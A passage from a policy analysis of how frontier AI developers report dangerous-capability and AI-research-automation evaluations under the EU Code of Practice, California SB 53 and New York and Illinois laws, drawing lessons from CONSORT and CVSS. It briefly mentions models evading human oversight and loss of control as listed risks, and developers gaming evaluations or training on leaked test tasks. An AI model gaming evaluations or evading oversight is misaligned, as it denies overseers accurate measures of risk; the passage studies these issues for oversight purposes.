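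The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. Twenty steps might take a skilled person an hour in total, while the next one takes a day. Because the attack is sequential, a model that fails at step 9 is not tested on steps 10 to 32. An attacker who knew how to do step 9 might get a lot of help from a model that scored only 8.

An evaluator could address these problems by publishing how far each attempt got, how long each step would take a person, and how well the model did when started from later steps. Labelling each step with its ATT&CK tactic would show which stages were hard for the model. The report should also state how much compute the model could use and whether anyone was defending the network, since a count of steps does not show whether a security team would have noticed the attack.

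### What developers can publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the profile of any participants, the main findings and the limitations. The second tier is shared only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and includes fully specified threat models, in-depth methods and detailed interpretation. The private tier covers a model's specific weaknesses, its specialised training data and private test sets.

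These tiers overlap with STREAM but are stricter in places.

| Information | STREAM | Forum's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | Public, with dangerous parts removed | Public, with dangerous parts removed |
| Human scores | Public | Public |
| Threat model | Type of attacker, route to misuse and capability of concern in public | Full version for trusted networks only |
| Elicitation methods | Public in detail; sensitive parts go to an independent party | Details for trusted networks; effort and general principles may be public |

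The Forum acknowledges that experts disagree about whether to publish elicitation methods. Many favor publishing them because readers can't judge a low score without knowing how hard the evaluators tried. Others fear that the details would teach people how to get more help with dangerous tasks from a model.

Both documents recommend including a sample question, but Reed and colleagues found none in the three reports they examined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum and published those reports after the tiers came out. Concern about misuse can't fully explain the omission, since a developer may black out the dangerous parts. Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions only in general terms, without a redacted example that would have shown readers whether the model had to recall facts or plan work.

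The tiers can also change with the result. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, because outsiders should be able to check that claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for a single model, but over time it would make the public record misleading, because reports on dangerous models would be less detailed than reports on weak ones. Attackers could also infer from a sudden lack of detail that a model was worth trying.

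A fixed public format would reduce that problem. Before testing, a developer could commit to publishing one broad rating for each stage, whatever the result, and to giving the tasks and transcripts to an outside reviewer, who could check that the ratings followed from the evidence. Attackers would learn something from even broad ratings about where a model helps most, but suppliers, laboratories and security teams would also learn where to strengthen their controls. Attackers can already try a public model at each stage, so they would probably learn less from the ratings than defenders would. Details of a particular way around the safeguards could help attackers more, so they belong in the private tier until the developer has fixed the weakness.

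Reviewers need their own rules for what to withhold. SecureBio lets developers ask for confidential business information to be removed but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. If it withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, so readers know whether they can rely on the public version.

SecureBio also withholds task-level scores from the developers themselves, reporting only summary statistics so that a company can't identify particular test tasks and train its model to pass them. It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those, which could mean that the other tasks have leaked. SecureBio could usually report a total for each stage and still follow this practice, provided that every stage had enough tasks. If a stage had only two or three, its total would come close to revealing the individual results.

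## What laws and official guidance require

STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers are voluntary, but the EU and California now require the largest AI developers to report on risk. Their rules specify many of the topics a report must cover, some in great detail. Developers still decide what most capability terms mean, and none of the rules requires a shared task list or a common scale for AI's part in the work.

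### Rules in force in December 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers can comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other suitable means. CSET says they have a strong incentive to sign the Code because regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act.

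California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). That act and Illinois SB 315 will both take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois delays some duties until 1 January 2028, including the annual audit (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)) and the transparency reports (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026)).

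### The EU's Model Report

The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Before putting such a model on the EU market, a developer that follows the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report must include:

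- the model's capabilities, and how people have used it and are expected to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models;
- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all test results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and, where applicable, human scores;
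- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months and explain what changed.

The samples and the conditions for the justification would fill two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in earlier model reports. But the full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public could still see as little as before. The developer publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

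The Code's item on use comes closest to requiring a report on AI's role in AI research. The Code does not specify how detailed this description should be, so a developer could satisfy the item with either a paragraph saying that engineers use the model for coding and for reviewing other models, or a rating for each of Epoch AI's sixty or so tasks. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways for risk assessments to draw on data about how people use models, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

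### Fourteen capabilities, mostly undefined

An appendix to the Code lists 14 model capabilities that developers must consider as possible sources of systemic risk. They include offensive cyber capabilities, long-horizon planning, evading human oversight and using tools. The eleventh entry is "capabilities to automate AI research and development". The Code doesn't define this entry or the related tenth entry, which covers models that replicate or improve themselves. Its glossary defines "deception", part of the fourth entry, but most of the other definitions concern procedure, such as "near miss" and "best practice".

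The appendix lists things to consider, so a developer does not have to rate its model on all 14. But the developer must analyse four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research also appears under loss of control, as a possible cause.

Two of the four descriptions include a rudimentary task list. The weapons entry lists design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. The cyber offence entry lists vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. The weapons entry and the Forum's biology list each have six stages, but only design, acquisition and release appear in both. The Code doesn't require a separate result for each stage.

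Developers also set their own risk tiers, the levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers can express their estimate of risk as a word such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or a range of percentages. One company could therefore report "moderate" and another "1–3%" for the same risk, and the Code contains no rule for converting one into the other.

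### California's public reports and confidential summaries

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it. The report must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

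A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a model card. The developer defines the thresholds in that framework.

The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon capable of mass harm, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The law does not define "expert-level." It could mean that the model answers questions as well as an expert, or that it enables a novice to do an expert's laboratory work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that these two readings could lead to opposite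 conclusions about the same model. The definition does not include automating AI research, although such automation could contribute to a loss of control.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't prescribe what the summary contains, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. An earlier version of the bill required public disclosure, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

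California's legislature found that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law has no standard form for risk assessments. Each year from January 2027, a state department must review three of the law's definitions and recommend updates. Those definitions determine which models and companies the law covers, so the review will not clarify what "expert-level" means.

### What New York and Illinois add

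The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report almost identical to California's. The main difference for a shared vocabulary is that a new state office will administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, in a form it prescribes. The law requires the statement to cover ownership and contacts, but the office can demand further information. It can also adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It is untested whether these powers allow the office to require a common form for reporting capabilities.

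Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds used in California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of those states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, and a summary and a redacted report become public within 30 days, according to a fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft. Two companies could therefore both pass even if their frameworks define the same danger differently. The audit would still discourage vague wording, because an auditor cannot confirm that a company kept to a threshold without knowing what counts as crossing it.

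The Illinois entries below on task detail and scales rely on the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

| Text | Contents prescribed | Capability terms defined | Task-level detail required | Common scale required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (in use) | Yes, in detail, for the AI Office | Few; 14 capabilities listed | For tests only | No |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, mostly as summaries | No; defines catastrophic risk | No | No |
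| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same as California | No; same definition of catastrophic risk | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Similar, plus published audit results | Follows the other two states | None mentioned | None mentioned |

### Two reports on the same capability

An invented case illustrates the effect of an undefined term. Two developers, Aster and Birch, both report under the EU Code on their models' ability to automate AI research.

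A model reaches Aster's first tier if it fixes, without help, at least half of 40 bugs from Aster's past experiments. Aster's model fixes 24, so Aster reports that the model has reached the tier. Aster also has a higher tier, which the model has not reached. Birch has a single tier, which requires a model to plan and complete at least five of ten month-long research projects. Its model completes two, so Birch reports that the model has not reached the tier.

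Both sets of tiers meet the Code's conditions because they describe capabilities, are measurable, and each include a tier that the model has not reached. Birch's model might fix 36 of Aster's 40 bugs, and Aster's model might fail all ten of Birch's projects, but a reader would probably conclude that Aster's model is closer to automating research.

The AI Office would notice the mismatch, because it receives descriptions of the tests and samples of the results, but it could not rank the models without running both tests on each. Someone who had only the public summaries might not notice the mismatch. Under SB 53, the same problem would remain even if each company published a truthful summary of its own assessment.

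If both companies also rated two tasks from a common list, such as "fix bugs in experiment code" and "decide which experiment to run next", the reader could compare the companies on each task.

### What other rules and guidance leave out

These gaps are common. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) drew on 25 earlier papers to list what a reader needs to know about an evaluation, including who did it, what it covered, what access the evaluators had and who paid them. They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, using 0 (absent), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive).

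The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes conflicts of interest. None stated when its findings would expire, for example after further training of the model. Averages for four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reporting was inconsistent even within one company.

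Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international statements and company policies. Only eight call for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two about evaluators' access and resources. The EU's rules, which they assessed using the third draft of the Code, scored a point on all nine items. Such a check measures little, since the rules got a perfect score and yet the final Code leaves most capability terms undefined. They scored frameworks yes or no on each item and reports on thoroughness, not the quality of the tests. The survey predates SB 53.

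The guidance from the international network of AI institutes, published by ISED in 2026, is more specific about individual results. Under this guidance, evaluators should report a confidence interval with almost every score. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. Evaluators should also disclose their ties to the developer and how far people checked any automated grading. Readers would still need these details with a shared task vocabulary, because two scores reported under the same task name can differ by chance.

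The guidance recommends openness by default but says evaluators should withhold dangerous data, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough test questions to keep models from learning the answers. It expects more use of report templates, including one from the US government's AI standards centre. The guidance is not binding and contains no list of tasks.

### Whether to mandate a vocabulary

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily adopted different parts of Epoch AI's proposal, but a regulator could require both to use the same list and scale for the same months. Auditors in Illinois could then check a company's rating against a public definition as well as the company's own wording. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague claim is hard to prove false. A prosecutor could more easily test a claim that a model "leads" 40% of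 a defined task, although both laws protect reasonable statements made in good faith.

The case against a mandate is that no list is ready. The researchers who wrote Epoch AI's list already see a need to revise it. If legislators had copied the list into law in June 2026, every correction would need an amendment. The EU's computing threshold shows how a fixed rule could become outdated. The Code's lead drafters thought the threshold may have suited the handful of models it covered when the AI Act passed, but warned that it could cover hundreds within a few years. They asked for regular reviews of the Code's safety chapter, such as every two years. Even a two-year interval is slow for AI research, given how far Anthropic's index rose in six months.

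Companies could also game a fixed list. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming, and a developer that wanted to avoid level 4 could add human decisions that change very little. More detailed reports would also take longer to produce and read. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators are often short of time, and the experts they interviewed said that policymakers tend to read reports only at a high level. Few officials would study sixty ratings for every model, so a summary figure would probably get most of the attention, which would raise the problems of weighting the ratings.

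These objections apply mainly to writing the list itself into law. Regulators could instead require each developer to publish its definition of every capability it reports on, the evidence behind each rating, and the version of any outside list it used. Aster and Birch would then have to show readers that their tiers measured different things. The list could stay with a technical body that revises it and tells companies how to convert old ratings into new ones.

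Existing rules allow developers to use a shared task vocabulary in their reports. The EU Code accepts any adequate format for risk estimates, and California and New York require large developers to describe how they incorporate industry standards into their frameworks. If a task vocabulary became such a standard, developers would have to explain how they took it into account, but these laws would not require them to adopt it.

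## Tests of reporting standards in medicine, software security and AI benchmarks

A law can require developers to use a reporting standard, but reports become more useful only if authors follow the standard and apply it in the same way. Researchers have studied whether people do this with two older standards outside AI: a checklist for reports of clinical trials and a score for the severity of software flaws. A newer record format for AI benchmark results has led to a large audit of what those results leave out.

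### CONSORT and reports of clinical trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Readers need to know how the assignment was done, because a doctor who can foresee the next one may steer healthier patients towards the new drug. In the mid-1990s, trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors responded to poor reporting with CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain, together with a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. The checklist had 21 items in 1996, 22 in 2001 and 25 in 2010.

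*Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The search for evaluations ended in March 2010, so the results concern the first two versions of CONSORT. The main analysis compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not on 27 outcomes: the 22 checklist items, four details of blinding (who was kept unaware of which treatment each patient received) and a total score.

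Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Those five were for the first four items in the table and the total score. A ratio of 1.81 means that adequate reporting was 81% more common in endorsing journals.

| What the report should explain | Ratio, endorsing to other journals | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers hid the next assignment from those enrolling patients | 1.81 | 1.25–2.61 |
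| How they chose the number of participants | 1.61 | 1.13–2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38–1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01–1.14 |
| How many participants each analysis included | 1.23 | 0.98–1.55 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56–1.62 |

The largest difference was in reporting how the next assignment was hidden, which 45% of trials in endorsing journals did adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere. Even in endorsing journals, more than half of the reports left out a detail readers need to judge whether the trial was fair. When Turner and colleagues excluded evaluations that did not strictly meet their definition of endorsement, the ratio for scientific background barely changed, from 1.07 to 1.05, but was no longer statistically significant.

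The review counted a journal as an endorser if it required authors to submit a completed checklist, recommended CONSORT in its instructions, or even just praised it in an editorial. The review could not establish whether editors checked that authors had followed the checklist, and authors at other journals may have used it on their own initiative. Lax checking and voluntary use would both make CONSORT look less effective than it is when authors actually use it.

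Dozens of journals have since begun to require a completed checklist, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*. As the title suggests, a ticked box is only the author's claim that the paper contains the item, so someone still has to check the paper against the checklist.

Other differences between the journals could also explain the results. A journal with careful editors may be more likely to endorse CONSORT and would probably publish fuller reports even without it. Eleven evaluations avoided this problem by comparing the same journals before and after endorsement. In these, the share of trials that fully reported how many participants they had analysed rose from 38% to 76%. But reporting may have been improving everywhere over the same years. Only four of the review's 53 publications reported adjusting for such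 factors, and none of the evaluations was an experiment. Turner and colleagues suggest a trial in which researchers ask some randomly chosen non-endorsing journals to endorse CONSORT. The abridged version of their review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), discloses that three of its authors led the development of CONSORT.

A later study of 177 stroke trials, *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, did adjust for some of these factors. Endorsement was still associated with fuller reports after allowing for publication period and the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. This makes prestige a less likely explanation, although impact factor is a poor measure of how carefully editors work. Progress has also been uneven. In *Quality of randomized controlled trials and systematic reviews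 in pediatric surgery*, the median trial reported 19 of the 37 items and sub-items in the 2010 checklist, and only one of 82 trials was adequately reported.

A more complete report does not necessarily describe a better trial. Four evaluations in the 2012 review used a common score to compare the quality of trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not, and none found a significant difference. The evaluations also used different definitions of "complete". Some researchers may have accepted an item if the report covered any part of it, although CONSORT's developers intended every part to be required. Raters therefore need rules even for a yes-or-no checklist.

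### CVSS and the severity of software flaws

Raters need such rules more when they have to judge degree. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10, and many companies use these scores to decide which flaws to repair first. A rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a fixed formula turns the values into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high" and scores of 9.0 or above as "critical". According to the specification, the score should not depend on the rater.

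*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested CVSS scoring with 196 people who had used the system at work for an average of 6.5 years. Few had formal training, and only 11 had taken the official course on version 3.1, the version in the study. Each participant used short descriptions to score four of eight real vulnerabilities, which came from a public database or the official examples. The study focused on three metrics that experts had described as difficult.

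| Metric | Flaw | Most common answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker must be) | Malicious image in Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Attack vector | Interception of a banking app's connection | Network, about 60% | 0.75 |
| User interaction (whether a user must act) | Malicious code in a web link | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
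| User interaction | Malicious code stored on a web page | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
| Scope (whether the damage spreads to other components) | Five flaws | Unchanged, about 60% each | 0.04–0.08 |

The last column gives Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when answers vary as much as random choices would. It equals 1 − *s*²/*σ*², where *s*² is the variance of the actual ratings and *σ*² is the variance if raters chose every level equally often. For *k* evenly spaced levels, *σ*² is (*k*² − 1)/12. With two levels, a 60/40 split has a variance of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for random choice, so the coefficient is only 0.04 even though a clear majority chose the same level.

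The coefficient can also make disagreement look too small. The answers for the banking app were about as divided as those for Acrobat, but the app's coefficient was much higher because most dissenters chose "adjacent network", the level next to "network". The same could happen with Epoch AI's six automation levels. If half the raters gave a task level 3 and half level 4, Finn's coefficient would be about 0.91, which Wunder and colleagues would class as "substantial" agreement. Yet the raters would be evenly divided on whether AI "leads" the task, which is what Anthropic's index counts.

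Readers cannot see these disagreements in the final score, even when it is given to a decimal place. The official score for the Chrome flaw is 8.8, which is rated high. If raters accept the official values for the other six metrics but disagree about attack vector and scope, the formula can give 7.8, 8.6, 8.8 or 9.6, and 9.6 is rated critical. Raters can also reach the same score for different reasons. For the code stored on a web page, one rater may say that a user must act and that damage spreads, and another may disagree on both points. With the other metrics at their official values, both get 5.4, so a company that compared only the final scores would think that they agreed.

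Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same entries again, mixed with two that were new to them. The severity band changed in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%). About 68% of participants changed at least one of their two ratings, as expected if each rating independently had a 43% chance of changing. Of the changed ratings, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, so an average over many flaws might have stayed fairly stable even though a single rating poorly predicted the same person's next one.

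Experience made no measurable difference. People who used the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The guidance for difficult cases is also spread over three documents. One question tested whether participants knew that "availability" officially covers only the operation of the affected software, not its data. 57% of participants included the data, which shows that raters can agree with one another and still depart from the definition.

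Some participants also disagreed about what CVSS was for. Two of the eight entries described missing protections, which make an attack easier but cause no damage by themselves. Under the specification, anything that causes no damage scores 0, but fewer than one in ten participants gave a 0 to either entry. One admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector because it forced the score down to "low". A formula cannot stop raters from choosing inputs that produce the result they want.

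The study probably overstates disagreement across CVSS as a whole, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult metrics. Raters at work also usually know more about a flaw than a short description contains, and colleagues often review their scores. However, Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most flaws were randomly selected, and 38% of its ratings still differed in severity from those in the US national database. That study used CVSS version 2, and neither study covers version 4.0.

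Most participants knew that scores depended on the scorer and still found CVSS useful, partly because customers and suppliers recognise it. Because CVSS has eight separate metrics, the researchers could also see that scope was a recurring cause of disagreement. With a single overall severity rating, they would have known only that raters disagreed.

### Evaluation Cards and AI benchmark results

Software usually marks the answers in AI benchmarks, so scores may depend less on a rater's judgement, but they still depend on how the test was run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a shared record format that combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what a record should contain. They report 10 interviews in the abstract and 12 in the main text.

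The format replaces a benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels: family, composite (a collection that combines several benchmarks), benchmark, split (a part of the benchmark) and metric. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. A reader can then see that another "MATH" score covers different questions. The system also maps different names for the same model or benchmark to one identifier, so that results under "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" don't look like results for two models.

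For each record, the software computes four signals.

| Signal | What the software checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the main settings needed to repeat the test | Hardware and random variation |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry | Whether the test was any good |
| Provenance and risk | Who reported the score, and known risks of using the benchmark | False statements about the evaluator's ties to the developer |
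| Comparability | Whether scores for the same test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed | Differences due to chance |

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the main text). They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, 95.6% lacked the limit on answer length, and 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They also compared records where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark. In this comparison of only 180 pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% on average.

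The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. Many of the empty fields may be due to the system's own limited coverage. It takes details such as a benchmark's purpose and limitations from separate benchmark cards, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore had no card, even if its developers had described it fully in a paper. Another field, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, depends on voluntary entries and was empty for every benchmark. The 10.7% figure therefore measures how much information the system had collected in one place rather than how much developers had published.

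Comparability was harder to assess because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. For the rest, Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates of disagreement. Scores from different parties diverged by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs, but in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) when they compared organisations on the same metric. Neither rate applies to the results reported by only one party, because those had no second score to compare.

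Some of these divergences could also be due to chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and two evaluators each run the test once with identical settings. Their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a difference that large would almost certainly have another cause, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for the number of questions.

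To compare kinds of benchmark, Reuel and colleagues tagged each one with one or more of 18 categories adapted from earlier research. Results reported only by the developer were most common for benchmarks of AI agents (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The paper's agreement figures are for a different task, in which two reviewers independently classified 730 recommendations from the 52 papers. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.865 to 0.895 where each recommendation took one label and a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, of 0.916 to 0.964 where several labels could apply. These figures support the classification of the recommendations, but they do not show that two people would give a benchmark the same tags or rate AI's part in a task alike.

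Evaluation Cards also has no equivalent yet of the comparison between journals that endorse a reporting standard and those that don't. The project shows what existing records lack, but not whether developers report more once readers can see the gaps. Interviewees liked it, and one thought the time it saved was "huge", but nobody has yet tested whether the cards help readers reach better conclusions.

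### Completeness, consistency and comparability

The CONSORT evaluations and the scorings of model reports under STREAM measured completeness. The CVSS study measured whether raters agreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Evaluation Cards measures completeness and checks whether scores are comparable when two parties have tested the same model. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others.

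Two AI companies could both publish a complete entry for the task "repair a failed training run" and still report levels that depend on which engineer did the rating. Each company could make its own ratings consistent with a detailed internal rule and regular training for its raters. The two companies' ratings would still not be comparable if one company's rule counted an engineer's approval as supervision and the other's counted it as close direction. The companies' O\*NET datasets show a similar problem, since their usage figures did not agree even though they used a common list of activities.

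Results can also be comparable without being complete. If two evaluators happened to run a benchmark with the same settings but published only their scores, readers could not tell that the scores were comparable.

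## How to test a task vocabulary for AI research

A developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator could test a task vocabulary for AI research by asking whether the list covers the work, whether raters agree, whether two companies' figures mean the same thing, whether the ratings track independent measures, whether the ratings help readers make better judgments, and whether a company can game the figures. Studies of CONSORT and CVSS answered some of these questions for other fields, but nobody appears to have published a test of Epoch AI's list that covers all six.

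Many of the methods already exist. The measures of agreement are standard in statistics, and the AI raters, the independent measures, the trials of agents on real research questions and the experiments with readers come from published studies. The invented examples, the gaming exercise, the thresholds for failure and the way the parts fit together are proposals. The thresholds are starting points that a first trial would probably change.

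### Coverage of the work

Epoch AI asked readers to point out tasks missing from its list, but a company could search for gaps more systematically by drawing a random sample of half-hours of research work. It would find out what the person or agent was doing in each half-hour and try to match that work to a task on the list. If 60 of 500 half-hours fit no task, the list covers 88% of research time, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

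*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would classify the activity on researchers' screens. Its categories include directing AI coding assistants, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour. A task list based on what people did before AI may omit such work, so it could cover less of what researchers do as AI's role grows. The software would miss anything researchers do away from a screen, and staff may object to it on privacy grounds. Short questions sent to researchers at random times would catch some of the work it misses.

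The tester should also publish what work makes up the uncovered 12% of hours. Omitting office administration would be harmless, but omitting the choice between research directions would leave out work that matters far more than its share of time suggests.

A list can also keep tasks that people no longer do. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) reports that O\*NET release 30.1 still listed darkroom film development among photographers' skills. A task that never appears in the sample is a candidate for removal, unless it is rare and important, like deciding to start a large training run.

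### Agreement between raters

Two raters can report the same percentage of AI-led tasks and still disagree about which tasks AI leads. In this invented example, they each classify the same 60 tasks.

| | B: AI leads | B: AI does not lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI leads | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| A: AI does not lead | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 18 | 42 | 60 |

Two raters each report that AI leads 18 of 60 tasks, or 30%. They give the same answer for 48 tasks, so raw agreement is 80%. But only 12 of the 18 tasks that one rater says AI leads are also on the other's list.

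Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance using the formula *κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label as often as before but assigned the labels to tasks at random. Here both raters would say "leads" by chance 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and "does not lead" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

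Sixty tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. By a common approximation, the 95% interval around 0.52 runs from about 0.28 to 0.76. With 600 tasks and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.45 to 0.60.

Raw agreement between raters is almost always high when few answers are "yes", as with Microsoft's labels for chats, so it would be of little use if AI led only a few tasks. A report should therefore give raw agreement, kappa and the number of tasks that the raters agree AI "led".

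The two-way split treats a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 the same as one between levels 0 and 5. Weighted kappa uses the full six-level scale and counts large disagreements more heavily. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A common choice is to weight each disagreement by the square of the distance between the levels, so that 3 against 4 counts as 1 and 0 against 5 counts as 25. Like averaging the levels, this weighting assumes that they are equally spaced.

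Weighted kappa, like Finn's coefficient in the CVSS study, can hide the disagreement that matters most to a headline figure. Suppose two raters put the same 40 of 100 tasks at level 1. Each splits the other 60 evenly between levels 3 and 4, but they agree on only half of these, as they would by chance. Weighted kappa is 0.91, which looks excellent, but ordinary kappa for whether a task is at level 4 ("AI leads") is only 0.29. A company that publishes the share of work at level 4 needs to report agreement at that boundary as well as across the scale.

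A tester also has to decide how much agreement to expect, since experts often disagree about research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. Raters should agree more about who did a piece of work than about how good it is. But the two judgements are hard to separate for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

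### Three AI models as raters

AI models can rate far more tasks than people can. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash rate 23,850 pairs of O\*NET tasks and activities across 923 occupations. A full run cost less than $100. The models scored each pair from 0 to 4 on three scales: how much reasoning it demands, how much physical work it involves, and how far rules restrict the use of AI. All three models received the same instructions of about 5,200 words, with worked examples and a test question for each boundary between levels.

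The models first rated each pair separately. Where they disagreed, each received reasoning from the first round and rated the pair again, and the majority label became the final one. To check stability, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran the whole process three times on 420 tasks. Pairwise agreement averaged 75.0% before the second round and 90.8% after it.

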